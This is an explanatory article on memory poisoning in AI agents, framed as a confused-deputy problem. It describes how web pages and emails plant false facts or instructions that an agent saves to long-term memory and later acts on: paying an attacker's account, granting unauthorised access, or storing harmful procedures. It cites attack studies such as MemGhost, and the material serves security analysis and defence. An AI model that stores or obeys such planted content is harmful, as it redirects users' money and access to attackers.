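# Confused-deputy risk in agent memory: how untrusted input becomes trusted stored knowledge

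## What are agent memory and the confused deputy?

Confused-deputy risk in agent memory is a security problem in AI agents that keep notes between conversations. Such an agent reads web pages, emails and other material that anyone may have written. It also has permission to write to a store of notes that its later conversations rely on. An outsider who cannot write to the store directly can still get a false claim into it by putting the claim where the agent will read it. "Agent memory" is a recent term from AI engineering, while "confused deputy" is a much older one from operating-system security. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a compiler destroyed a company's billing records.

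### Agents, tool calls and the context window

A large language model takes in text and produces text, but on its own it cannot look up a price, send an email or save a file. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can read, write and act as well as answer. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses nearly the same definition.

A developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. When a tool would help, the model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues with another request or a final answer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model itself never runs anything.

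For example, a user might ask a business travel assistant to find a hotel near a conference. The model requests a search, the software runs it and returns a list of hotels, the model requests the page for one of them, and the software returns the page's text. Anyone who can edit that page can therefore put text into the conversation. In Anthropic's API, that text even arrives in a message with the "user" role, though inside a block that marks it as a tool result.

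The model can refer only to what is in its context window as it produces output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory. The window holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, the tool definitions, every tool result and document, and the model's own output. Engineers measure its size in tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic's newer models have room for a million tokens and its older ones for 200,000.

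Agents need notes even when the context window is large. Language models relate every token to every other, so a window with *n* tokens has *n*² pairs, and Anthropic reports that recall of details gets worse as the window fills. Developers therefore commonly have the agent write notes outside the window and bring them back when they are relevant.

### What lasts between sessions

A session is one continuous interaction between a user and an agent. According to *Conversational Context*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, a session contains the messages and actions in order, plus temporary data such as the items in a shopping cart. Short-term memory is the information kept within a session. Long-term memory is a store that persists after the session ends and that later sessions read from.

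The Agent Development Kit's *Memory* gives an example of how information passes from one session to another. In the first session, a user mentions that their favourite project is Project Alpha. The program then adds the finished session to the long-term store. Later, the user opens a new session with a different agent and asks which project is their favourite. This agent has a tool for searching the store and can find the answer there.

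In the earlier session, the surrounding program, not the agent, saved to memory automatically once the conversation was over. So a memory write has to mean any operation that adds to or changes long-term memory, whether the model calls a tool for it or the software does it automatically. The stored content also varies. One of the kit's storage options keeps the full conversation and searches it by keyword. Another has a language model extract what looks meaningful and merge it with older memories, so a later session may read a model's rewording of what the user typed.

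Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, divide long-term memory by content. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as that the user is allergic to nuts. Experience memory holds what the agent tried and how it turned out, such as that a train website rejected the corporate card but paying by invoice worked. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, such as the steps for filing the monthly expense report. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the most damaging place for a bad entry, because the agent carries out the procedures it loads, while a fact only informs its reasoning.

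Terminology in this field is not settled. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides memory into factual, experiential and working memory, the last being the workspace for a single task. It calls the split between short-term and long-term memory too coarse for current systems, since one container often serves both purposes and the difference lies only in when the software writes to it and reads from it. That criticism is fair for architecture, but the coarse split is still the useful one for security because it separates text that disappears with the session from text that returns in later sessions.

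Whatever the content, a memory system has the same three parts. Dash and colleagues write it as (*S*, *W*, *R*):

- *S* is the store.
- *W* is the write function, which takes the agent's current context and produces an update to the store.
- *R* is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some of the stored entries.

Hu and colleagues add the agent's behaviour to the picture. In a slightly simplified form, their agent chooses its action at time *t* by

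*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ, *Q*)

where *o*ₜ is what the agent observes at that moment, *m*ₜ is what retrieval has returned from memory, *Q* is the task, and π is the model's policy, meaning its way of turning these inputs into an action. Some systems retrieve once at the start of a task and others do so repeatedly. On the writing side, the raw material for new memories includes tool outputs as well as the agent's own reasoning and plans. The text of a web page can therefore affect an action by two paths: directly, as part of *o*ₜ, or much later, as part of *m*ₜ.

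### Prompt injection and memory poisoning

Prompt injection uses the direct path. A prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. This can happen because the model receives its whole context window as one run of tokens, with no structural boundary between instructions and data. Suppose someone edits the hotel's page to include an instruction to recommend this hotel above all others. If the model complies, the user gets a bad recommendation. In the next session, the page is no longer in the context window, so the attacker needs the agent to read the text again to succeed again.

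Memory poisoning means getting a false or harmful entry into long-term memory so that it affects later sessions. Dash and colleagues point out that this takes only one successful write. Suppose the page instead claims that companies attending the conference reimburse stays only at this hotel chain, and the claim is stored as a fact about the employer's travel policy. When the user wants a room in another city a month later, retrieval returns the entry and the agent books with the chain, even if the hotel has since taken the page down.

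"One write" slightly understates what the attacker needs. Dash and colleagues list three conditions for success: the agent must make a write, the write must contain what the attacker wants, and a later session must retrieve the entry through a matching query and be influenced by it.

The two attacks can overlap, since an injected instruction can make the agent save something to memory. But memory poisoning can also work without an instruction, as with the reimbursement claim, which is just a false statement that looks worth saving.

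### Hardy's compiler

Hardy writes that the confused deputy incident happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, about eleven years before he described it. He calls his account nearly true, with inessential details changed. The incident involved no language model and nothing that resembled persuasion.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers ran it by typing a command and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT, a name fixed in its code. To allow this, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory,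 in a file called (SYSX)BILL.

A customer learned that name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and opened the file. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

It is hard to say which line of code was at fault. The code that wrote debugging output to a file the user chose was correct when it was written, but according to Hardy it became wrong when the compiler received the license. To notice this in advance, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

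Hardy rejects every version of the obvious fix, which is to have the compiler check the output file name. The compiler cannot refuse every directory but the user's own, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot simply refuse SYSX either, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. A ban on (SYSX)BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files, and the compiler would need a change whenever Tymshare added another. The operating system's own rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

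### Principals, privileges and ambient authority

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from both the user who started it and the license. It should have used the license for the statistics and the user's authority for the debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which authority a given request relied on.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, puts this into a compact form. A principal is anything that can hold permissions, such as a person, a service account or a program. A privilege is a pair (*o*, *r*) of an operation and a resource, and Priv(*p*) is the set of privileges that principal *p* has. With a user *U* and a deputy *D*, a program that acts on the user's request, a confused deputy occurs when

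1. (*o*, *r*) is not in Priv(*U*),
2. (*o*, *r*) is in Priv(*D*),
3. *U* sends a request to *D*, and
4. *D* carries out (*o*, *r*) as a consequence.

At Tymshare, the privilege was permission to write to the file (SYSX)BILL. The compiler had this permission and the customer did not, but the customer's request led the compiler to use it.

Taken literally, these conditions also cover harmless cases. The customer had no right to write to (SYSX)STAT either, yet every run of the compiler caused a write there, as Tymshare intended. Gallo therefore also tests whether the request picked out the target and whether the requester was entitled to cause the action. The write to the statistics file is acceptable because the customer did not choose the file and the compiler was doing its own housekeeping. A payment service that moves money through a bank on a customer's order is also acceptable, even though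 the customer has no direct access to the bank's systems, because the customer is entitled to cause that payment. The write to the billing file is a confused-deputy problem because the customer chose the target and had no right to have anything written there.

The license is a case of ambient authority, which is permission a program has because of its identity, regardless of the request it is serving. A program with ambient authority only has to name an object and an operation, and the system checks whether that program is allowed to do it. The name itself carries no permission. Anybody could type "(SYSX)BILL", but when the compiler repeated the name, the system silently applied the compiler's rights instead of the customer's. Unix and Windows still work largely this way, since a program normally runs with the permissions of the user who started it.

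Tymshare's engineers tried to fix this within the existing scheme by adding a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", or state whether it was using the license or the user's authority. A request to open the billing file under the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files, and the changes spread through the system. The scheme also depends on every programmer remembering to choose the right authority each time.

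### Capabilities

Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference to an object that also carries the right to use it in certain ways. Anyone can know and repeat a file name, but only a program that holds a capability can use the access it grants. A Unix file descriptor is similar. Once a program has opened a file, it holds a number that points into a table only the operating system can change, and it writes through that number without giving the file name again.

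In a capability system, the compiler would start with a capability for the statistics file alone instead of a license for the whole directory. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the destination. The trick with the billing file would fail before the compiler did anything, because the user would know the name (SYSX)BILL but have no capability to write there. The compiler would not need a list of sensitive files, and a file name could not make it confuse its two sources of authority, because each write would use a specific capability supplied by either Tymshare or the user.

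Hardy adds that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists (tables of who may do what to each file), and that they performed excellently. These claims deserve some caution because he gives no measurements and was senior architect at Key Logic, whose operating system, KeyKOS, was built on capabilities. He also warns that systems which added capabilities on top of the older mechanisms sometimes got the drawbacks of both. His main claim has better support. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in a formal model of programs that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different.

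Capabilities, however, tie the choice of target to the right to act on it only at a single step, when one program calls another. Gallo argues that this is enough for the compiler but not for longer chains, in which a program may keep a capability from one job and use it in another that should never have had it. Even Tymshare's compiler, which properly holds the capability for the statistics file, could write a user's debugging text into that file if it had a certain kind of bug. Gallo finds the problem most acute in AI agents, which carry out many steps in a row while holding their own credentials, the user's delegated access and the permissions of each tool.

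## Why is an agent that writes its own memory a confused deputy?

An agent with long-term memory resembles Hardy's compiler because it uses its own permission to write while handling input from people who lack that permission. The comparison is useful but not exact. OpenClaw's developers, who make an open-source personal agent, do not treat this kind of attack as a vulnerability on its own.

### A supplier's new bank account

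Suppose a small company uses an agent for bookkeeping. The agent can browse the web, read the company's email, save notes to long-term memory and make payments. In March, the owner asks it to update the company's list of suppliers. The agent reads on a web page that a paper supplier has changed banks and has a new account number. This is false, and the account belongs to the page's author. The agent saves the number with the other details it has collected.

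In April, when the page may no longer exist, the supplier sends a genuine invoice and the owner tells the agent to pay it. The invoice gives no bank details, so the agent searches its memory, finds the note from March and sends the money to the wrong account.

This example is invented, but the security company Forcepoint has published a threat model with the same structure. In that model, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent retrieves and trusts weeks later in unrelated tasks.

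### The four conditions

In the bookkeeping example, the page's author is the requester and the agent is the deputy. Gallo's four conditions for a confused deputy apply separately to the memory write and the payment.

| Condition | Hardy's compiler | Memory write in March | Payment in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester lacks the privilege | The customer may not write to the billing file | The page's author may not write to the agent's memory | The page's author may not spend the company's money |
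| The deputy has the privilege | The compiler may write anywhere in its directory | The agent may save notes | The agent may make payments |
| The requester sends a request | The customer types a file name | The agent reads the page | The agent reads the note based on the page |
| The deputy acts as a consequence | The compiler overwrites the billing file | The agent saves the account number | The agent pays into that account |

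The first two conditions are easy to meet. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) studies an attacker who cannot directly access the agent's memory and gets no feedback from it. The attacker can still email the user, which requires only the user's address, and the agent decides for itself what to record from the messages it processes.

The third condition holds only if we read "request" broadly, because the page's author sends nothing to the agent. The agent fetches the page itself. Gallo defines a request as a message, possibly with a payload, between the parts of a system that carry out steps. A tool result containing a web page fits that definition.

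Gallo does not count the compiler's writes to its own statistics file as a confused-deputy problem, because the customer did not choose that file. A memory write can at first seem just as harmless, because the agent keeps notes for its own use and the author of a page it reads never names a file.

That impression depends on treating the whole memory as a single resource. If the resource is instead the record of the supplier's bank details, the page's author chose both the record and its new value, and had no right to change it. The same page might also list the supplier's opening hours, which the owner would probably be happy for the agent to save without asking. Whether saving outside text creates a confused deputy therefore depends on the entry and on what later sessions will do because of it.

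### The write and the payment

The web page's author benefits from the agent's authority twice. In March, the agent uses its write permission to store a claim from the page in the company's own records. In April, it uses its permission to pay to send money where the page's author chose.

The payment is harder to catch, because the owner really did ask for it. Gallo's remedy for confused deputies, which he calls Proof-of-Continuity, shows the difficulty. It ties every action to the request that started it. The original request carries a set of privileges *C*₀, and each step passes on a set no larger than the one it received:

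*C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ

A privilege missing from *C*₀ therefore cannot appear later in the chain. In Gallo's example, someone asks an agent to summarise a document that contains an injected instruction to delete files. If *C*₀ contains only the privilege to summarise that document, the deletion is invalid, even if the agent has permission to delete files for other purposes.

In April, however, *C*₀ contains the privilege to pay the supplier's invoice, because the owner gave the instruction. The payment fails the check only if the privilege also specifies the correct account, and the owner left the agent to look that up. The payment has two causes, the owner's instruction and the stored claim. Gallo's model follows a single chain of causes from one origin, and he leaves chains that merge to future work. If a check covers only the April session, the payment looks like a valid request from the owner.

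A check has a better chance in March, provided it takes into account what caused the write. Gallo proves that no system can have all of these properties at once:

- It decides whether to allow an action purely from the permissions a program holds, whatever caused the action.
- A program can hold authority of its own alongside the authority that comes with a request.
- No request can make a program use authority that the request did not carry.

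Suppose the bookkeeping agent's owner dictates a supplier's account number on Monday and the agent saves it. On Tuesday, the agent saves a false number from a web page. Both times, the same agent performs the same operation on the same store. A rule based only on the agent's permissions must either allow both writes, which lets in the false number, or block both, which leaves the agent without a memory. To allow only the first, the rule must also use information about where each write came from.

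Gallo (2026) argues in *Beyond Proof of Possession* that a key proves who is acting, but not whose request led to the action. An agent may present the same key in two requests, and a write may be admissible in only one of them.

### Why the later session cannot see the source

When the agent reads the page in March, its context window contains the full text in a block marked as a tool result. The agent then saves a short sentence in its own words. In April, retrieval returns that sentence without the page. Unless the software recorded the source separately, the model has no reliable way to tell this account number from one the owner dictated.

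Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes this problem in an actual agent. According to the company, OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and the output of third-party add-ons in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. The agent could record the source in each note, but the source label would then be written by the same model that had just read the attacker's text.

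In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler describes the danger as an attacker changing what the model later treats as legitimate context. He uses the term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted data with trusted data and using the result as a shared input, which he considers very hard to trace. The false account number is a simple case because it sits in a list of genuine supplier details, all in the agent's own wording. Habler adds that companies often assume AI memory is accurate because it is permanent.

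Hardy's compiler received the request and did the damage in a single run. During that run, the system still had the information to connect the name with the customer, but no way to use it. The bookkeeping agent makes the payment weeks after reading the page, and the company may have switched to a different model by then.

### A false statement without a request

One objection to the label is that the page may contain only a false claim that the supplier has changed banks, with no instructions to the agent. The agent then does its normal job with bad data, as a human bookkeeper might after receiving a forged letter. On this view, the problem is fraud or poor fact-checking and has little to do with access control.

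Attacks without an obvious command seem possible. The Russian news report *ИИ-агентов научили помнить — теперь их память можно взломать* (2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that plants false memories through emails and calendar invitations. The researchers who built it warn that malicious entries can look like ordinary information, so they consider traditional prompt-injection defences unsuitable. But their attack still begins with hidden instructions in the email or invitation, so it does not show that a statement without instructions is enough.

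The objection is weaker than it looks, because Hardy's customer gave the compiler no improper command either. The customer supplied a file name, which is data, where the compiler expected one, and the compiler did its normal job with it. The system erred by applying the compiler's authority to a choice the customer had made, and the agent does the same when it stores the new account number.

The flaw exists even when the page is true. Suppose the supplier really has changed banks and announces it on its website. The agent saves the new account number in the same way, and the payment arrives. Nobody loses money, but a web page has still changed the company's payment records without the owner's approval. An access rule that bars web pages from changing payment records would prevent this without anyone having to check whether the supplier had really moved its account.

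The confused-deputy label fits best when a stored claim can cause something that its source had no right to cause. If every fact from an outside source counted as misused authority, an agent could learn nothing from the web without becoming a confused deputy. An agent that remembers the wrong opening hours for a museum and repeats them to its user only has bad data, while one that sends money to an account chosen by a stranger has also misused its authority.

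### Why a capability to write does not help

Hardy's solution, the capability, does not transfer easily to agent memory. It protects the billing file because the customer has no capability for that file and so cannot pass one to the compiler. The bookkeeping agent, however, is supposed to write to its memory, so it must hold a capability for the store. The page's author only has to provide content that the agent will consider worth saving, without supplying a capability or even knowing where the store is.

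Smaller capabilities would help somewhat. The session that reads supplier websites could hold a capability for a notebook of contact details, and only the owner could supply one for the payment records. The agent could then save the opening hours but not the account number. This works only if the company decides in advance which facts are sensitive and stores them separately, and if the April session ignores any account number it finds in the notebook. Many agents instead use general-purpose notes, where a single file may contain both sensitive and other facts.

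Proof-of-Continuity has a gap here as well. Gallo's rule limits what a request can cause, but a program may also start its own actions, as the compiler does when it updates its statistics. He acknowledges that an attacker could influence a program to treat an action caused by a request as one it started itself. This mistake is easy to make with memory writes, because an agent also saves notes on its own initiative. To close the gap, *Beyond Proof of Possession* also requires that every action pass through the check, which Gallo calls complete mediation, and that the system correctly identify what caused the action.

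Tracing a note to its source is difficult with a language model. The compiler received the file name through a separate input, so an engineer could trace it through the code. A model produces its note from everything in its context window, including the owner's instruction, the web page and older memories. A cautious system might therefore treat the note as coming from the least trusted text in the window, but then it would also treat anything the owner dictated in the same session as untrusted.

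### OpenClaw's position

OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files and loads the main ones at the start of every session. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists the kinds of security reports that its developers commonly close without action, including "Prompt-injection-only chains without a policy, auth, or sandbox bypass." An earlier version of the page gives the more general requirement that a report must demonstrate a bypass of authentication, policy, the sandbox, an approval step or another documented boundary.

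OpenClaw confirmed this position to The Hacker News in July 2026 (*New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents*, 2026), after Zhang and colleagues used emails to plant false memories in the agent. Their attack, MemGhost, bypasses none of the listed boundaries, because the agent writes the false entry with its own tools.

This policy partly reflects OpenClaw's security model, in which each installation has one trusted operator or a team whose members trust one another. The developers tell operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model, and to limit the damage by restricting who can contact the agent and what it can do. If every successful manipulation counted as a vulnerability, the developers would have to accept reports that they could not close with an ordinary patch. The developers also recommend passing untrusted email to a separate reader agent that has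 no memory, file or shell tools and gives the main agent only a summary. They objected that Zhang and colleagues had not tested this arrangement.

A reader agent would remove the direct path from the email to the memory tool. But it might not stop the false bank account from being saved, because an accurate summary of the email would include the new bank details, and the main agent could then save them to memory.

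The main reply to OpenClaw is that the missing boundary is the fault. A deputy's action normally passes the permission check because the deputy has the permission. Nobody bypassed a check at Tymshare either, since the compiler's license covered the billing file. Under the standard OpenClaw applies to prompt injection, the customer would have had nothing to report. The Hacker News makes a similar criticism of MemGhost, that an outside message became lasting, trusted context with no visible point at which anyone approved it.

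OpenClaw's developers say that operators should treat anyone who can modify the installation's stored state as a trusted operator. The sender of a malicious email can change the memory files through the agent, even though nobody chose to trust the sender as an operator. The developers also warn that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them.

OpenClaw does have a boundary between the model and the operator for its settings. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a flaw in that boundary. The agent has a tool for changing the configuration, and a guard blocked changes to a hand-written list of protected settings. As developers added settings, the list came to omit some that needed protection. A model influenced by prompt injection could then save unsafe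 changes, including some that affected command execution and credential forwarding. Hardy predicted this weakness for a compiler with a list of forbidden files.

Unlike a memory attack, the configuration flaw involved the failure of an existing guard, so OpenClaw's policy is consistent. But the guard shows that the developers already see a reason to stop a manipulated model from making some lasting changes. If a company's agent pays invoices using account numbers stored in its memory, a false number can do as much harm as a bad setting.

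OpenClaw told The Hacker News that it was considering source records, audit logs and confirmation prompts for memory writes based on external content. According to its documentation, the software now labels the origin of each indexed piece of memory as owner, agent, untrusted or system, and keeps the label outside the text so that the text cannot change it. A background process that consolidates memories discards untrusted candidates before the model sees them. However, the developers say these exclusions do not stop a tool with the necessary access from writing to the memory files directly.

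## By what routes does untrusted content reach trusted memory?

Untrusted content reaches memory through the same interfaces an agent uses to save ordinary notes. These interfaces differ in who chooses the entry's wording and who records its source.

### What a memory write contains

Anthropic's memory tool gives its model Claude a directory of files that persists across conversations. Claude requests file operations, and the developer's application carries them out on storage the developer controls. To create a file, Claude supplies a command, a path and the text. To change a fact, it supplies the old wording and the new. Anthropic's documentation lists no field for the text's source in either request. The developer's code could add the time and session to each file, but it could not tell from the request alone whether the text came from the user or from a web page in the same context window.

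Mem0 and LangMem, two memory products for developers, take in conversations rather than finished notes. A language model extracts apparent facts from each conversation and stores them as separate statements. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that these statements could omit who said them and any sign of doubt.

| Interface | What goes in | Who words the entry | Who records the source |
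|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's memory tool | A command, a path and text | Claude | Claude, if it mentions the source in the text, or the developer's own code |
| OpenClaw's memory files | Edits to plain text files | The agent | The software, through a separate label on each indexed piece |
| Mem0 and LangMem, as Kwon tested them | A conversation | An extracting language model | The extracting model, if it keeps the speaker in the text |
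| Trails, original version | Content, confidence, source and identity | The agent | The agent |

Trails is a software framework for AI agents with a shared memory. *ADR-0052* (2026), one of the project's design records, describes a flaw in `memory.learn`, the framework's original call for saving a fact. In the record's example, an agent saves the claim that a software library is safe to use. It gives its confidence as 0.99, names a security audit as the source and gives a trusted bot's identifier as its own. The system doesn't check whether the audit took place or whether the agent is that bot.

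A high confidence value moves an entry up the results when other agents search later, and a false date can make the entry look newer than it is. An agent could also use a second call, `memory.correct`, to suppress another agent's fact for an invented reason, or to replace its own doubtful claim with a confident version.

The record's name for this, "the confused deputy problem applied to knowledge", fits only some of these cases. An agent that lies about its identity is abusing its own access, even if no outsider is involved. An agent is a confused deputy when it honestly copies a claim from a web page, such as that an audit found the library safe, into the content field and enters "security audit" in the source field. The page's author has then supplied both the fact and its provenance. In the replacement design, the software itself fills in the identity and the time.

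### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues examined OpenClaw and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, and identified four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. Each channel *C*ᵢ has a trigger condition τᵢ, which prompts a possible write, and a decision function φᵢ, which takes the agent's context and returns 1 if the write goes ahead and 0 if not.

The simplest channel is an explicit instruction. Text in the context tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it. For example, a user might ask the agent to remember a seat preference. A similar sentence on a web page has the same effect if the model follows it.

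When a developer's system prompt tells the model to save relevant or important information, all incoming text becomes a candidate for storage, and the model judges what qualifies and how to word it. The bookkeeping agent's false account number fits this route, because the page only stated the number and the agent decided it was worth keeping. Anthropic suggests that developers can restrict what Claude saves to a particular topic, but restricting it to supplier information would not have helped here, since the false number was supplier information.

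Compaction starts when the conversation reaches a size limit or the session ends. The summary's content depends on both the compaction prompt and how the model summarises. The size limit can be low; Hermes compacts its memory at 2,200 characters.

Compaction can also put outside text in a more trusted position. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 automatic compactions in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents. Every time, the software inserted the summary into the conversation as a user message, so text that first arrived as a tool result can return under the user's role. Hermes similarly copies long-term memory into the system prompt at the start of each session.

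The remaining channel turns a finished task into a reusable skill, which the agent keeps in procedural memory. When the agent notices something about its own work, such as a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction from the user or a successful result, it decides whether the work would make a useful procedure and, if so, writes it down. Suppose the bookkeeping agent once paid an invoice after looking up the bank details on a supplier's website. If the skill includes that lookup, whoever controls the website can influence later payments. OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues tested it, does not have this channel.

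### Nine vulnerabilities

Dash and colleagues attribute the risk in these channels to nine vulnerabilities, which they divide among the model, the prompts and the architecture.

Two routes into trusted memory result from the model's own limitations. The model does not separate instructions from data, so a sentence in a document can act as a command to save something to memory. It also cannot reliably attribute a statement to its source when several sources share the context window.

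Two routes come from the prompts. A write policy such as "save important information" lets the model decide what qualifies, so a harmful claim can satisfy the policy. Compaction prompts typically do not require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, and the model chooses what to keep by how important it seems.

The architecture has five:

- The software does not check an entry between the model's decision to save it and storage.
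- User messages, tool outputs and old memories share one context, where text from any source can affect what the agent saves.
- An outsider can bring on compaction by supplying long text, and so make sure that a false claim is in the window when the model writes the summary.
- The agent can save a new skill without inspection or approval.
- An agent that improves its skills treats every step that ran without an error as validated. It then builds later versions around a harmful step and makes that step harder to remove.

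These nine problems are related. Dash and colleagues describe the unchecked skill as the procedural-memory version of the unchecked entry, and the shared context makes the model's difficulty with sources worse. Separating the problems still helps show who can fix what. Developers can rewrite a vague policy or add a check before storage without waiting for a model that never confuses data with instructions.

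### Six classes of attack

Dash and colleagues represent a memory poisoning attack as a triple (*x*, *C*ᵢ, *t*), where *x* is the text the attacker supplies, *C*ᵢ is the channel, and *t* is the instruction the attacker wants in memory. The write succeeds if the store afterwards contains *t* or a paraphrase of it.

| Attack class | What the attacker supplies | Channel | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | An instruction to remember something, sometimes phrased as the user's preference | Explicit instruction | Strong |
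| Conditional command insertion | An instruction that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | Explicit instruction | Strong |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | One claim repeated until it looks important enough for the summary | Compaction | Strong |
| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false statement that resembles the facts the agent should keep | Standing policy | Weak |
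| False precedent insertion | An invented record of a past task and how it succeeded | Standing policy | Weak |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task containing a harmful step | Finished task | Weak |

A strong signal is a pattern in the raw text that a detector could find, such as a command to store something. Text with a weak signal looks like ordinary content. For example, one network guide names an outside website as the normal place to re-enter Wi-Fi passwords but gives the agent no instructions. In the tests, agents stored false statements of this kind, far more often in Hermes than in OpenClaw.

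The repetition attack's placement is debatable. Dash and colleagues allow the attacker to repeat the claim in different words, without any command, which might be about as hard for a detector to recognise as a single false statement.

Fei and colleagues found a similar division in compaction summaries. An agent read material in which they had planted instructions to pay an attacker, and GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries. Of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account or address, 219 marked it as suspicious. When the attacker's text gave an account number as plain data instead, the summaries mostly kept it without marking it as suspicious.

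This difference can affect which account the agent pays. In one test, a user gives the agent their landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which lists a different account. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. A program called Progent uses the user's request to derive a policy for which actions the agent may take. The policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when Progent derived it from the summary, but never when Progent used the user's own messages. Using a stronger model to derive the policy from the summary lowered the rate to 59%. Progent normally derives its policy once per session, but Fei and colleagues changed it to do so at every request because agents otherwise completed few of the later tasks.

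They also prove a limit for any system that sees only text. Let *p*_L be the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A)

where *P*_L and *P*_A are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are. If the imitation is perfect, the distance is zero and the system must accept the forged account number as often as a real one. A better summary cannot change this. An injected command is easier to catch because legitimate records seldom contain anything like it.

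### Hearsay stored as fact

Memory systems can turn doubtful text into trusted knowledge without an attacker. Kwon built a test agent that grants or denies access to resources according to the clearance level in its memory. In the basic scenario, someone tentatively remarks in passing that a user called Alice has become an administrator, although her real clearance allows only viewing. Mem0 and LangMem both stored all five phrasings of the remark as confident statements that Alice was an administrator. A third store kept each message word for word, so it preserved the tentative wording. Kwon also tried four models as the extractor in Mem0, and each removed the doubt in at least four of five cases.

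Kwon tested how wording affects the access agent by giving five models the same false claim in seven wordings, without any memory product. When the claim was stated flatly, every model wrongly granted 81% of requests, a figure that reflects the mix of requests in the test. Falsely citing an official "system of record" gave the same result. Naming a user as the source substantially lowered the rate for only one model, to 47%.

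Expressions of doubt had a much larger effect. When the claim was that Alice was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models never granted access, and the other three granted it 24% to 40% of the time. But "reportedly" hardly helped: four models still granted access 81% of the time, and the fifth 68%. In 18 of the 19 cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted access based on "reportedly", it acknowledged that the evidence was weak.

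In Kwon's other scenario, the remark was once true, because Alice had been an administrator before losing the role. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their memory and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, both products kept the old role as a plain fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Part of this error is unavoidable, because a memory product can't record a change that is missing from its input. Rewriting the remark this way adds to the error by removing the doubt that might have made the agent check.

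Some memory stores remove fewer qualifiers than others. Zep, which organises memories as a graph of facts that change over time, never stored a "probably" statement as certain in 12 trials. But it stored rumours as fact in 11 of 12 trials and dropped the source's name in all 12, although it kept the original message alongside the new fact.

Keeping the original wording also has limits. With word-for-word storage and no warning, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped granting access, while the other four models wrongly granted 72% of requests. Kwon had more success instructing the extracting model to preserve doubt, which cut wrong grants from 45% to 10%. Three of the models made no wrong grants when they could check the memory against a second source, a reliable staff directory. These are small, constructed tests by one independent researcher, so they do not show how often the problem occurs in real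 use. The instruction also offers little protection against an attacker, who can state a lie without expressing any doubt.

### Claims that gain authority

A true claim can also gain authority it should not have, like the account number of a supplier that really had changed banks. Suppose an agent reads in a third party's report that its user lives in Seattle and saves "The user lives in Seattle." The entry is now identical to one based on the user's own statement, but only the user's statement should allow the agent to change their profile. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this loss of source limits authority collapse. They define a false upgrade of authority as

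Π̂(*m*) ⊈ Π(ℓ*(*p*, *H*))

where *m* is the stored memory, *p* the claim it contains and *H* the conversation it came from. The label ℓ* classifies the claim by its source, and Π gives the uses that this label permits. Π̂(*m*) is the set of uses that the stored wording implies. An upgrade has happened if the wording implies a use that the source did not permit.

Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of conversations, with the same claim and later task in both halves of each pair. In one conversation the user states the claim. In the other it comes from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. They looked for upgrades such as an outside procedure becoming a standing rule, or an assistant's suggestion becoming the user's decision.

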